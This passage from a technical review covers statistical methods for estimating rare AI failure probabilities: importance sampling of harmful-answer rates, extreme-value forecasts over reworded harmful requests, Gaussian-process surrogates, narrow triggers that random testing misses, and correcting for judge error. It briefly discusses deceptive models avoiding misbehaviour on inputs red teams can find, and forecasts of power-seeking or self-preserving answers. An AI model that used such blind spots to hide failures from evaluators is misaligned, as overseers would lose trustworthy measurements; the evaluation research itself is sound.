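Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the elicitation probability r(x) of a single request. Their proposal is a modified copy of the model that is more prone to harmful answers. The copy writes the answers, a judge marks the harmful ones, and each gets the weight

w = ∏ P_original(token) / P_copy(token),

where the product runs over all the tokens in the answer and each probability depends on the tokens before it. If the copy is too similar to the original, it rarely writes anything harmful. If it is too different, its harmful answers are ones the original would almost never give. Angell and colleagues therefore compared many versions on a tenth of the requests and used the best one for all of them.

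They report that the method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The second claim is hard to check because their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. When the true probability is 10⁻⁴, those samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answer in the reference sample, so for the remaining requests with a true probability of 10⁻⁴, the reference value is about 1.6 times too high on average.

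The method did less well when Liu and colleagues compared it with their own. On their toxic-story prompt, 40 estimates averaged 35% too high, and their standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from ordinary sampling. The main improvement was that only 11% of the estimates were 0, whereas ordinary sampling would give 0 about 84% of the time.

On the three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate, the average estimate was 31% too low for one, 44% too low for another and 129% too high for the third. The effective sample size for the third was 1.0, so a single answer determined almost all of the estimate. Liu and colleagues used only a few prompts and may have tuned a rival method less carefully than its inventors did. Still, the gain over ordinary sampling clearly varies a lot between requests.

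Liu and colleagues directly measured the effect of a missed region by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. Estimates from the modified copy went from 3% too high under the original definition of toxicity to 58% too low under the widest one.

Estimates of r(x) that need little compute allow comparisons that would otherwise take millions of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, but ordinary sampling with 100 samples per request also found a large one, with 11% of the original requests producing a harmful answer, compared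 with 61% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording, so an evaluator who wants p has to average over many wordings.

Some of the estimates are extremely low, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. No sample of practical size could confirm such a number. Such a low estimate means that the original model is very unlikely to give the harmful answers that the copy wrote, but the original may answer harmfully in other ways that the copy rarely uses.

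Calculating the weights requires the probability of every token under both models, and making the copy requires access to the original's internals. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can do neither. Angell and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to reasoning models and long conversations, but longer outputs would make the weights more uneven. If the logarithm of the ratio for each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, 300 answers of 200 tokens are worth about 180 equally weighted ones. With 300 agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens, one or two would carry almost all the weight. Preventing this would require a copy far closer to the original, which would then fail less often.

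### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces failures. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small evaluation in which no query is likely to produce a failure. Even a query that the model has never answered harmfully can have a measurable elicitation probability, so they examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

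They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)),

which increases with r(x) and has no upper or lower limit. They then rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially in the tail:

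ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores gives estimates of a and b. One query in n then scores above −(ln n + b)/a, and converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability in an evaluation of 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. Then −ln r is 9.2 for the highest and 13.8 for the tenth, so it shrinks by a third when queries become ten times as rare. If the pattern continues, it is 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to have a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, 170 times the highest value in the evaluation.

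Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 model-written queries for each. In most experiments, r(x) was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the top ten.

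| Forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The fit to all the scores did worse because it describes typical queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones. For the highest elicitation probability, the top-ten method was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was a factor of 47, so some of the remaining forecasts missed by a very large factor, though many of these involved probabilities too small for the error to matter much in practice. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts,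 which would have given a developer some false reassurance, compared with 72% for the fit to all scores.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the harmful information. In that test, the forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. But this version required at least 100 answers per query, so an evaluator with 300 agent runs could cover only three queries. Jones et al. and Angell et al. both suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate the elicitation probabilities from fewer answers.

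Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of five percentage points. They point out that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

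The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges, and they depend on only ten queries. The tests also relied on the assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Forecasting for billions of queries would mean extending the line much further than anyone has checked.

### Failures that leave no trace in the tail

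In the running example, the evaluator can extrapolate from the tail of the limit-state function g, but not from the elicitation probabilities, which are all 0 or 1 because the agent is deterministic. One task in 30 has a g below 1.46, and one in 300 has a g below 0.65. With probability on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through these two points reaches g = 0 at a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 1.6 times the true value. With 300 random runs, the evaluator has to estimate the slope from roughly ten low scores, and chance could easily make their average spacing a third too small or too large. The estimate could then be anywhere from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻³. This range is wide, but it is much more informative than the upper bound of 0.0099 from counting 300 clean runs.

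Suppose, as in the subset simulation example, that unclear instructions have no effect on g until the agent suddenly fails. The line depends only on time pressure and gives an estimate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. It would give the same estimate if sudden failures never happened, or if they happened on one task in 1,000 and the true failure probability were 1.2 × 10⁻³. Even at that rate, 300 runs have a 74% chance of containing no sudden failure.

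A mathematical guarantee about extreme values does not prevent this, because it describes what happens as samples become very large, and 1,000 queries may be too few to show the part of the distribution that produces the worst outcomes. In the example with a forecast of 1.7%, suppose one query in 20,000 contains a phrase that raises the elicitation probability to 90%. The evaluation has a 95% chance of missing every such query, in which case its ten highest scores would contain no sign of them. A deployment of 100,000 queries would almost certainly include at least one.

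Importance sampling has the same weakness if the proposal never reaches the phrase. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so any method that searches for one would estimate the probability as 0. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center is looking for methods that could similarly estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it, partly because a deceptive model might avoid misbehaving on any input that a red team could find.

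The Center proposes estimating the probability from the structure of the network. For instance, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active on 1% of inputs, the estimate would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features are independent, but a deceptive model might well activate them together. A more general version models the distribution of activations in one layer and uses it to calculate the distribution in the next, until it reaches the output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this approach for simple networks with random weights. Its main theorem concerns the average error over random weights as the layers become very wide, so it doesn't cover trained models. In 2024, the Center reported that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling on trained transformers.

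## What happens when the prior is wrong

Every method that needs fewer runs than counting relies on an assumption about untested inputs. For a surrogate, this assumption is the prior. A prior is misspecified if it doesn't match how the system behaves, as happened when ProEval borrowed results from the wrong source models.

The prior can matter more than the data. The three earlier runs of the agent, at time pressures of −1.73, 0 and 1.73, gave g values of 3.7, 3.5 and 1.77. Three surrogates can fit these runs perfectly and still give different probabilities of failure from time pressure. A surrogate that continues the last two values in a straight line gives the correct probability, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a very long length-scale fits a parabola through all three values. The parabola reaches zero at a pressure of 2.77, so the estimate is 2.8 ×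 10⁻³, twelve times too high. With a length-scale of 1 and the average result as the prior mean, the predicted g returns to that average beyond the last test and never reaches zero, so counting predicted failures gives an estimate of 0.

Enough data will outweigh almost any prior when the unknown is a single number, such as the bias of a coin, but may never do so when the unknown is a function. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, quote the statistician David Freedman's warning that the coverage of Bayesian intervals for a function depends on the details of the prior.

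### Smoothness assumed too high

The surrogate's kernel determines how many derivatives the function is assumed to have. The squared exponential kernel assumes infinitely many, which rules out kinks and jumps. Even the running example violates this assumption, because g has a kink where time pressure replaces clarity as the main danger.

Bayesian quadrature can still converge to the right answer when the prior assumes too much smoothness. *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings* (Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu, 2018) considers a kernel that assumes r derivatives when the true function, which takes d parameters, has only s derivatives. The error after n tests shrinks as n^(−s/d), which is as fast as if the evaluator had known s and chosen the right kernel. This requires the tests to be well spread, as on a regular grid, with no input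 far from a test and no two tests much closer together than the rest.

The spacing matters because, with a smooth prior, the calculation uses the difference between two neighbouring test results as a slope. In the earlier one-parameter example, tests at 1 and −1 each get a weight of 0.49. Tests at 1 and 1.1 get weights of 3.09 and −2.55, because the calculation extends the slope between them back towards the centre. If a small irregularity raises the second result by 0.1, the estimate falls by 0.26.

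In simulations on the interval from 0 to 1, Kanagawa and colleagues measured the worst-case error for functions with one derivative. When they spaced the n tests evenly, the error fell roughly as 1/n whether the kernel was built for one derivative or four. When they placed the tests in close pairs, the error still fell roughly as 1/n with the correct, one-derivative kernel, but only as n^(−0.75) with the four-derivative kernel. Random tests also produce close pairs. Among 300 random tasks in the running example, the closest two are typically about 0.008 units apart.

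Wynne, Briol and Girolami (2020), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness*, found the same for a Gaussian process's predictions, even if the evaluator keeps refitting the kernel as results come in. Their error bound includes the ratio of the largest gap between tests to the smallest, raised to the power of the number of extra derivatives the kernel assumes. If the ratio is 10 and the kernel assumes two extra derivatives, the bound is 100 times larger. Assuming too few derivatives only slows convergence, so a rougher kernel is safer when the evaluator is unsure.

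These theorems describe how the error shrinks as the number of tests grows, so they may be a poor guide to the error after 300 tests. For a function of two parameters with one derivative, the error is only guaranteed to shrink at a rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of tests, which is no faster than random sampling. The theorem of Kanagawa and colleagues also does not cover squared exponential kernels, tests chosen in response to earlier results, or functions with jumps, such as a pass-or-fail verdict.

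A wrong prior affects the interval more than the estimate. If the kernel's parameters are fixed, the posterior standard deviation shrinks at a rate set by the assumed smoothness. When the tests vary one parameter and the prior assumes four derivatives, doubling the number of well-spread tests divides the standard deviation by about 16. If the function has only one derivative, the actual error may only halve. The interval therefore becomes too narrow, while the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

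### A length-scale fitted to the results

Evaluators usually fit the length-scale and variance to the results. When the results are all identical, as in the earlier case of 300 clean runs, this fit can leave the surrogate with no uncertainty.

More data don't necessarily solve the problem. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, analysed a close approximation of the squared exponential kernel with a fitted scale. They proved that, for a large class of functions with limited smoothness, the probability that a 95% credible set contains the true function falls to zero as data accumulate. Widening the set by a constant factor doesn't prevent this. Coverage fails because the fitted scale makes the surrogate too smooth. For extremely smooth functions, widening the set by a constant factor is enough to make it reliable.

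They also simulated noisy measurements of one wavy function, repeating the experiment 100 times. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the function's highest value, and their average width over the whole function.

| Method | Coverage at the peak, 100 tests | Coverage at the peak, 1,000 tests | Average width, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 1% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Standard fit, intervals widened by ln n | 96% | 100% | 1.82 |
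| Fitted scale corrected by ln n | 35% | 50% | 0.75 |

At another point on the function, the standard intervals covered the true value 92% to 98% of the time, so an evaluator who checked only there would have found nothing wrong. With yes-or-no data, coverage at the peak fell from 29% after 100 tests to 12% after 500.

Hadji and Szabó studied the function itself, not its integral. Bayesian quadrature may be less affected, because errors at peaks and troughs partly cancel in an average. But a failure probability depends on the extremes, and a surrogate that is too smooth tends to flatten the peaks in severity. This would make the estimate too low and the interval too narrow.

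A Gaussian process's intervals can be unreliable even when its kernel is correct. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, used the correct kernel and fitted only the variance. For a fixed function smoother than typical draws from the prior, the intervals were unreliable when the measurements had no noise. With noise, either the intervals were unreliable or the predictions converged more slowly than they could have.

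### Behaviour that changes across the input space

A standard kernel uses one length-scale everywhere, but an agent might respond gradually to time pressure on ordinary tasks and abruptly once the pressure becomes extreme. Most random tests are ordinary tasks, so ordinary tasks mostly determine the fit.

Suppose g falls by 1 per unit of time pressure up to 2.5, as before, but by 2 per unit above that. The agent now fails at a pressure of 3 instead of 3.5, so the probability of failure due to time pressure rises from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.35 × 10⁻³. Only about two of 300 random tasks have a pressure above 2.5, so they provide little evidence of this change. A surrogate that continues the ordinary trend gives an estimate about six times too low. If the agent instead becomes more cautious and g falls by only 0.5 per unit above 2.5, it fails at 4.5, and the same surrogate's estimate is nearly 70 times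 too high.

The interval can exclude the truth in both cases, because its width reflects how g varies on ordinary tasks. Neiswanger and Ramdas expect that refitting the length-scale will probably help only if the function is about equally smooth everywhere.

Adaptive testing can correct this kind of error. AK-MCS would soon test a task near the predicted boundary at 3.5. In the first case the agent would fail by a wide margin, and in the second it would pass comfortably, so the predicted boundary would move toward the true one. This works because the surrogate already predicts failures in roughly the right part of the input space.

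### Intervals that allow for a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas keep the Gaussian process but don't assume that its prior is correct. They divide each candidate function's prior density by its posterior density and, for 95% confidence, keep every function whose ratio is below 20. They therefore reject a function only if the data have made it at least 20 times less plausible than it was before testing.

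Whatever the prior, the expected value of the ratio for the true function stays at 1 throughout testing. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true function therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set throughout testing, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose tests and decide when to stop.

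In the simulation, the true function came from a prior with a length-scale of 1, while the surrogate used 3. After three tests, the ordinary 95% band was already narrow and failed to contain the true function, and further tests didn't correct it. The robust band was very wide at first, but it contained the function and narrowed as tests accumulated. When the prior is correct, the ordinary band is narrower and just as trustworthy. Like conservative Bayesian inference, the robust method gives up precision to avoid depending on details of a prior that the evaluator can't defend.

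Bounding the failure probability p tightly requires a narrow band for g. The share of the input distribution where the band's lower edge is at or below zero gives an upper bound on p. In the running example, if that edge is 1 unit below the true g everywhere, the bound is 0.0097, barely lower than the 0.0099 from 300 runs without a failure. If the edge is 0.5 units below, the bound is 0.0020, about six times the true p.

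The method still needs a correct description of the measurement noise. When the noise was twice as large as assumed, the robust band no longer reliably contained the function. The method also needs some limit on how wildly the function can vary, or the bands are too wide to be useful.

### A failure region that no test has found

A surrogate can be accurate near every test and still miss a failure region. The estimate is then too low by roughly that region's probability, and the interval usually doesn't account for the region either, because the surrogate predicts with high confidence that it is safe. Yeh measured how often this happens in a controlled comparison of ways to choose the next test.

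Many newer methods use an optimisation algorithm to search the whole input space for each test, whereas AK-MCS picks each test from a fixed population. Yeh compared five of these optimisation algorithms with methods that use a population, on 11 engineering and mathematical problems with 2 to 100 inputs. All methods used the same type of surrogate, the same starting tests and the same stopping rule, and the five algorithms had equal search budgets.

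Contrary to the main hypothesis, which was fixed before the experiments, a hybrid of swarm search and gradient-based search did not do best. In 66 accuracy comparisons with other algorithms that used the same criterion, the hybrid won 6, tied 41 and lost 19. Against two population methods, it won none, tied 23 and lost 21.

Four of the problems had four failure regions each. One of them closely resembles the running example: g is the smallest of 3 − u1, 3 + u1, 3.25 − u2 and 3.5 + u2, and another 18 inputs have no effect. Yeh counted a region as learned if its estimated probability was within a factor of two of the true one.

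On the three problems with 2 or 20 inputs, gradient-based search left at least one region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs when it chose one test at a time. An evolutionary algorithm did so in 39 of 60 runs and the hybrid in 16 of 60. Swarm search, a genetic algorithm and AK-MCS did so in nine of 180 runs combined. Gradient-based search probably failed so often because most of its starting points led to the same dominant region.

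Across all methods and all four problems, 198 of 1,660 runs ended with an unlearned region, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability.

| Runs | With an unlearned region | Median estimate ÷ true p | Lowest estimate ÷ true p | Accepted by the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 20 inputs, one test at a time | 123 of 360 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 5 |
| 2 or 20 inputs, batches of 4 or 8 | 53 of 960 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 12 |
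| 100 inputs, one test at a time | 14 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 100 inputs, batches of 4 or 8 | 8 of 240 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns cover only the runs with an unlearned region. Four runs in the last row gave an estimate of exactly 0 when the true probability was 3.5 × 10⁻³.

This analysis of underestimation was exploratory, because Yeh had not specified it before seeing the data. The result also follows partly from the definitions. By definition, every unlearned region had an estimate below half its true probability, so the total would be too low unless the other regions were overestimated by enough to compensate. Their combined estimate, however, had a median of 95% of its true value and never exceeded it by more than 6.5%.

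The stopping rule accepted 17 of the 198 runs, with estimates between 0.38 and 0.89 times the true probability. In 13 of the 17, the tests came from a population, as in AK-MCS, so this safer way of choosing tests doesn't remove the problem. The rule relies on the surrogate's own uncertainty, which can be close to zero in an undiscovered region.

In total, the rule accepted 487 runs, and 3.5% of them had an unlearned region. The other 181 runs with an unlearned region used up their budget (300 tests for the problem with 20 inputs) before meeting the rule, but so did 992 runs that had learned every region. An evaluator who runs out of tests therefore can't tell from this alone whether a region is unlearned.

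A later experiment found underestimation even when there was apparently only one failure region. On a model of a 23-bar truss with 10 inputs, three of the algorithms were very good at finding the test that their selection criterion ranked highest. Because that test was usually close to the design point, they put most of their tests there and were inaccurate about failures elsewhere. After 200 tests, their median estimates were 0.31, 0.73 and 0.92 times the true value. The median for AK-MCS, whose tests were much more spread out, was 1.01 times the true value.

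Yeh added this problem after seeing the earlier results and worked out the explanation afterwards, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker. But it fits the convergence theorems, in which a wrong prior does more harm when tests are clustered.

Yeh could measure all of this only because the failure regions were known, so the results don't show how often a surrogate would miss a region in a system where they are unknown. Failure regions could well be harder to find in AI systems, because in these problems g changes steadily on the way to each region, and in an AI system it may not.

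### A narrow trigger

Suppose an agent fails on a region of tasks with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, and that its behaviour there is unrelated to its behaviour on neighbouring tasks. The trigger might be a particular phrase or file name. The probability that 300 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰ = 0.9997.

An evaluator who put the chance of such a trigger at 10% before testing should still put it at 9.997% after 300 clean runs. If the trigger exists, testers would need about 3 million runs, or $1.4 billion at $466 each, for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, but a deployment of a million independent tasks would probably set it off.

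A smooth surrogate makes things worse by predicting safety inside the trigger region. If the region is centred on the average task in the running example, it is a disc with a radius of only 0.0014. The nearest of 300 random tests is typically about 0.07 away and gives a g of about 3.5. With a length-scale of 1, that single test reduces the surrogate's standard deviation at the centre of the disc to 7% of its value before testing. AK-MCS's selection rule would not favour a test there, because the prediction is so far above zero and has so little uncertainty. Further tests nearby would only reduce the surrogate's uncertainty more.

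Choosing tests cleverly can beat random sampling only if the evaluator assumes some link between tested and untested inputs. Suppose K of N equally likely inputs cause failures, and the evaluator considers every set of K inputs equally likely to be the failing set. A test result then doesn't help locate the remaining failures, so every untested input is an equally good choice for the next test. Any plan for 300 different tests has the same chance of finding a failure as 300 inputs drawn at random without repeats.

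If some inputs are more common than others, the evaluator can do better by testing the most common ones first. But the gain is small unless the 300 most common inputs account for a large share of all use. Random sampling also has an advantage over a fixed plan, because its upper bound on p is valid wherever the failures are.

Neiswanger and Ramdas make the same point about functions in general. Without some restriction, a function could take any value at an untested input, however close that input is to a tested one.

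### Checks on a surrogate

A *leave-one-out* check can test the prior without further runs. For each run, the evaluator refits the surrogate without it, predicts its score, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. If the prior is right, about 5% of these ratios, or 15 out of 300, should be above 2 or below −2. A much larger number suggests that the length-scale is too long or the variance too small. If the large errors are all in one part of the input space, the agent's behaviour probably changes there.

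This check can give overly good results after an adaptive search, because a test with a close neighbour is easy to predict. Leaving out whole clusters at a time gives a fairer result. Checking the runs with the lowest g separately also helps, since the intervals of Hadji and Szábo did well in one place but almost always missed the peak.

*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to the leave-one-out errors. The evaluator can compare the resulting intervals across kernels to choose the prior that best suits the system. The coverage guarantee requires the tests to be exchangeable with the inputs to be predicted, as independent random draws are. Tests that AK-MCS selects don't meet this condition.

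Fitting several kernels to the same runs shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. In the three-run example, the estimates were 0, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.8 × 10⁻³, so the data were clearly not enough to determine the probability. Agreement between kernels is less informative, because all the usual kernels predict that an input surrounded by safe runs is safe, and would therefore miss the narrow trigger.

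The evaluator can also reserve some random tests and never use them to fit the surrogate or choose other tests. Yeh suggests independent validation samples but hasn't tested how well they work. They measure the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary tasks without distortion from adaptive selection. But even if the surrogate correctly predicts whether the agent fails on all of 60 reserved tasks, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 4.9%. If it has missed the failures from unclear instructions in the running example, there is a 0.6% chance that at least one of the 60 tasks will produce such a failure and reveal the mistake. Graded scores can reveal a problem sooner if g is already lower than predicted on less extreme tasks.

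Tests spread deliberately over unusual inputs are better at finding large failure regions. In the running example, nine tasks evenly spaced on a circle of radius 4 around the average task will always include at least one from each failure region. This works because there are only two parameters. With eight more parameters that have no effect, only about one direction in 5,000 at that distance leads to the failures from time pressure. In either case, these tests would miss a narrow trigger near the average task.

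The most complete check uses *planted failures*. The evaluator builds a version of the agent that fails on a known set of tasks, and someone who doesn't know which tasks those are repeats the whole procedure. Unlike the other checks, this one can reveal that the judge misses failures or that the task generator never produces the relevant situation. If the procedure finds all 20 of 20 independently planted failure regions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of regions of that kind.

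Twenty repetitions of 300 runs at $466 per run would cost $2.8 million. Replacing the agent with a formula, such as the fitted surrogate with an added failure region, would cost almost nothing, but it would test the search and the stopping rule without testing the judge or the task generator. Both versions are informative only about failures like the planted ones, so an evaluator who plants only broad, smooth regions will learn nothing about narrow triggers.

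## How to report the uncertainty

After 300 runs, an evaluator may have several numbers for the same agent, such as an upper bound of 0.0099 from counting and an estimate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ from a surrogate. Both can be correct, but readers can use them only if the evaluator states what kind of number each one is and the assumptions behind it.

### What the two kinds of interval promise

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true failure probability p in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever p is. That 95% is not the probability that p lies in the particular interval the evaluator has calculated. A 95% credible interval gives that probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, illustrate the difference with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that an astronaut leaving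 for Mars would want to know how likely their own spacecraft is to last, and would take little comfort from a confidence statement about an imaginary population of similar ones.

The choice between a confidence interval and a credible interval hardly matters when many runs fail. If 30 of 300 runs fail, both intervals run from about 7% to 14%, assuming a uniform prior for the credible interval.

When no test fails, the upper credible bound and the upper confidence bound can be far apart. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that the developer has fixed a known fault. The probability of failure per run, p, is 10⁻⁶ if the fault is fixed and 10⁻² if it remains. After 300 runs without a failure, the probability that the fault remains drops from 5% to 0.26%, so the 95% upper credible bound on p is 10⁻⁶. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.0099, almost 10,000 times higher.

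The gap arises because the figure of 10⁻⁶ comes entirely from the prior, which excludes values that the confidence bound allows. A system with p = 0.005 would complete 300 runs without a failure 22% of the time, but this evaluator gave that value zero probability.

### Mean, median and upper bound

The same belief also shows how much depends on which summary the evaluator reports.

| Summary of the belief about p | Before testing | After 300 clean runs |
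|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Mean | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% upper bound | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% upper bound | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 99.9% upper bound | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

Before testing, the mean is 500 times the 95% upper bound, because almost all of the expected harm comes from the unlikely case that the fault is still there. The mean is the chance that the next task fails. Multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the expected number of failures, so it is the right summary for harms that add up. The median only describes the more plausible case. An upper bound is useful for checking whether p is below a required level, but it doesn't show how large p could be above the bound. Here, moving from 95% to 96% would raise the bound by a factor of 10,000.

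None of these summaries gives the chance of at least one failure in a deployment. For 1,000 tasks, that chance is 5.1% before testing, nearly all of it from the 5% case. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 39% if p is set to the mean and 0.1% if it is set to the median. The evaluator has to apply the formula to each possible value of p and average the results, weighted by probability, so a report should include the whole distribution, or at least several of its quantiles.

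### Sources of uncertainty

An interval usually covers only one or two of the reasons why an estimate might be wrong.

| Source | Can the evaluator put a number on it? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes | An interval that allows for related test inputs |
| Surrogate error | Yes, if the prior is right | An interval from the surrogate and the results of checks on it |
| Judge error | Yes, if people label enough outputs | Rates of missed failures and false alarms, with intervals |
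| Choice of prior | No | Results under several priors |
| Input distribution | Only for the sampling error in the logs | Results under several plausible distributions |
| Changes to the model since the test | Not without new tests | The exact version tested and any repeated tests |

Surrogate error changes the estimate as well as the width of the interval. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, keep this error separate from the randomness of the inputs. They assume the surrogate is off by a fixed number of standard deviations and calculate the failure probability with the first- or second-order reliability method. They then repeat this for a few other error values and take a weighted average of the resulting probabilities.

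In the running example, consider only failures from time pressure, and suppose the surrogate's predictions of g have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the surrogate has no error, the failure probability is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. If it is off by 1.73 standard deviations, the probability is 4.2 × 10⁻³ in one direction and 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the other. Weighting these three values by 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 gives an average of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, almost the same as the posterior mean given earlier for this case. Reporting all three values also shows how much of the uncertainty more tests could remove.

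The last three sources in the table have no agreed probability distribution. Varying the assumption and showing the results side by side is more honest than putting a prior on the choice of prior, because the evaluator would then have to defend that prior too. For example, p rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.3 × 10⁻³ for the customer whose tasks have an average time pressure of 1. If a model update made the agent fail at a pressure of 3 instead of 3.5, p would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻³, and the evaluator could not detect the change by analysing the old runs.

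### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁴, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs. A million outputs then contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, plus about 1,000 safe outputs, so about 92% of the flags are false and the flag rate is 11 times p. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the site's rules. The team therefore tunes the model's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms.

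If the evaluator knows both error rates, there is a simple correction. Let v be the share of outputs that the judge flags, s the share of real failures it catches, and e the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags. Then

v = sp + e(1 − p), so p = (v − e)/(s − e).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and add the uncertainty in s and e, which the evaluator has to estimate from outputs that people have labelled. If the judge grades n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ safe outputs and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

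[v(1 − v)/n + (1 − p)² e(1 − e)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − e)².

For rare failures, the middle term dominates. With a million graded outputs, 10,000 labelled safe outputs and 100 labelled failures, the standard error is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times p, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.09% when the true rate is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the true value. If the evaluator assumes 0.11%, the estimate is negative. This happens whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, as noted in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 10% would take about 100,000 labelled safe outputs.

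Dobi and colleagues correct their figures only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In this example, that rate is 92% of the measured rate, so the evaluator needs the correction but can't calculate it accurately. Having people read the roughly 1,090 flagged outputs is much easier. They would confirm about 90 failures, and dividing by the judge's catch rate of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 per million, with a standard error of about 11% if the catch rate is known.

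Human review of the flags doesn't find the failures that the judge misses. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and in one test it reported a defect rate of zero. According to the study, a judge's reported rate of 0% does not, by itself, put any upper limit on the true rate. An upper bound on p requires a measured catch rate. In the running example, 300 runs without a flag give an upper bound of 0.0099 for a perfect judge, 0.011 for one that catches 90% of failures, and 0.05 for one that catches 20%.

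Measuring the judge's catch rate requires examples of the catastrophe, which the evaluator may have to stage. If the judge catches all 20 staged failures, its catch rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, provided that real failures are no harder to recognise than staged ones.

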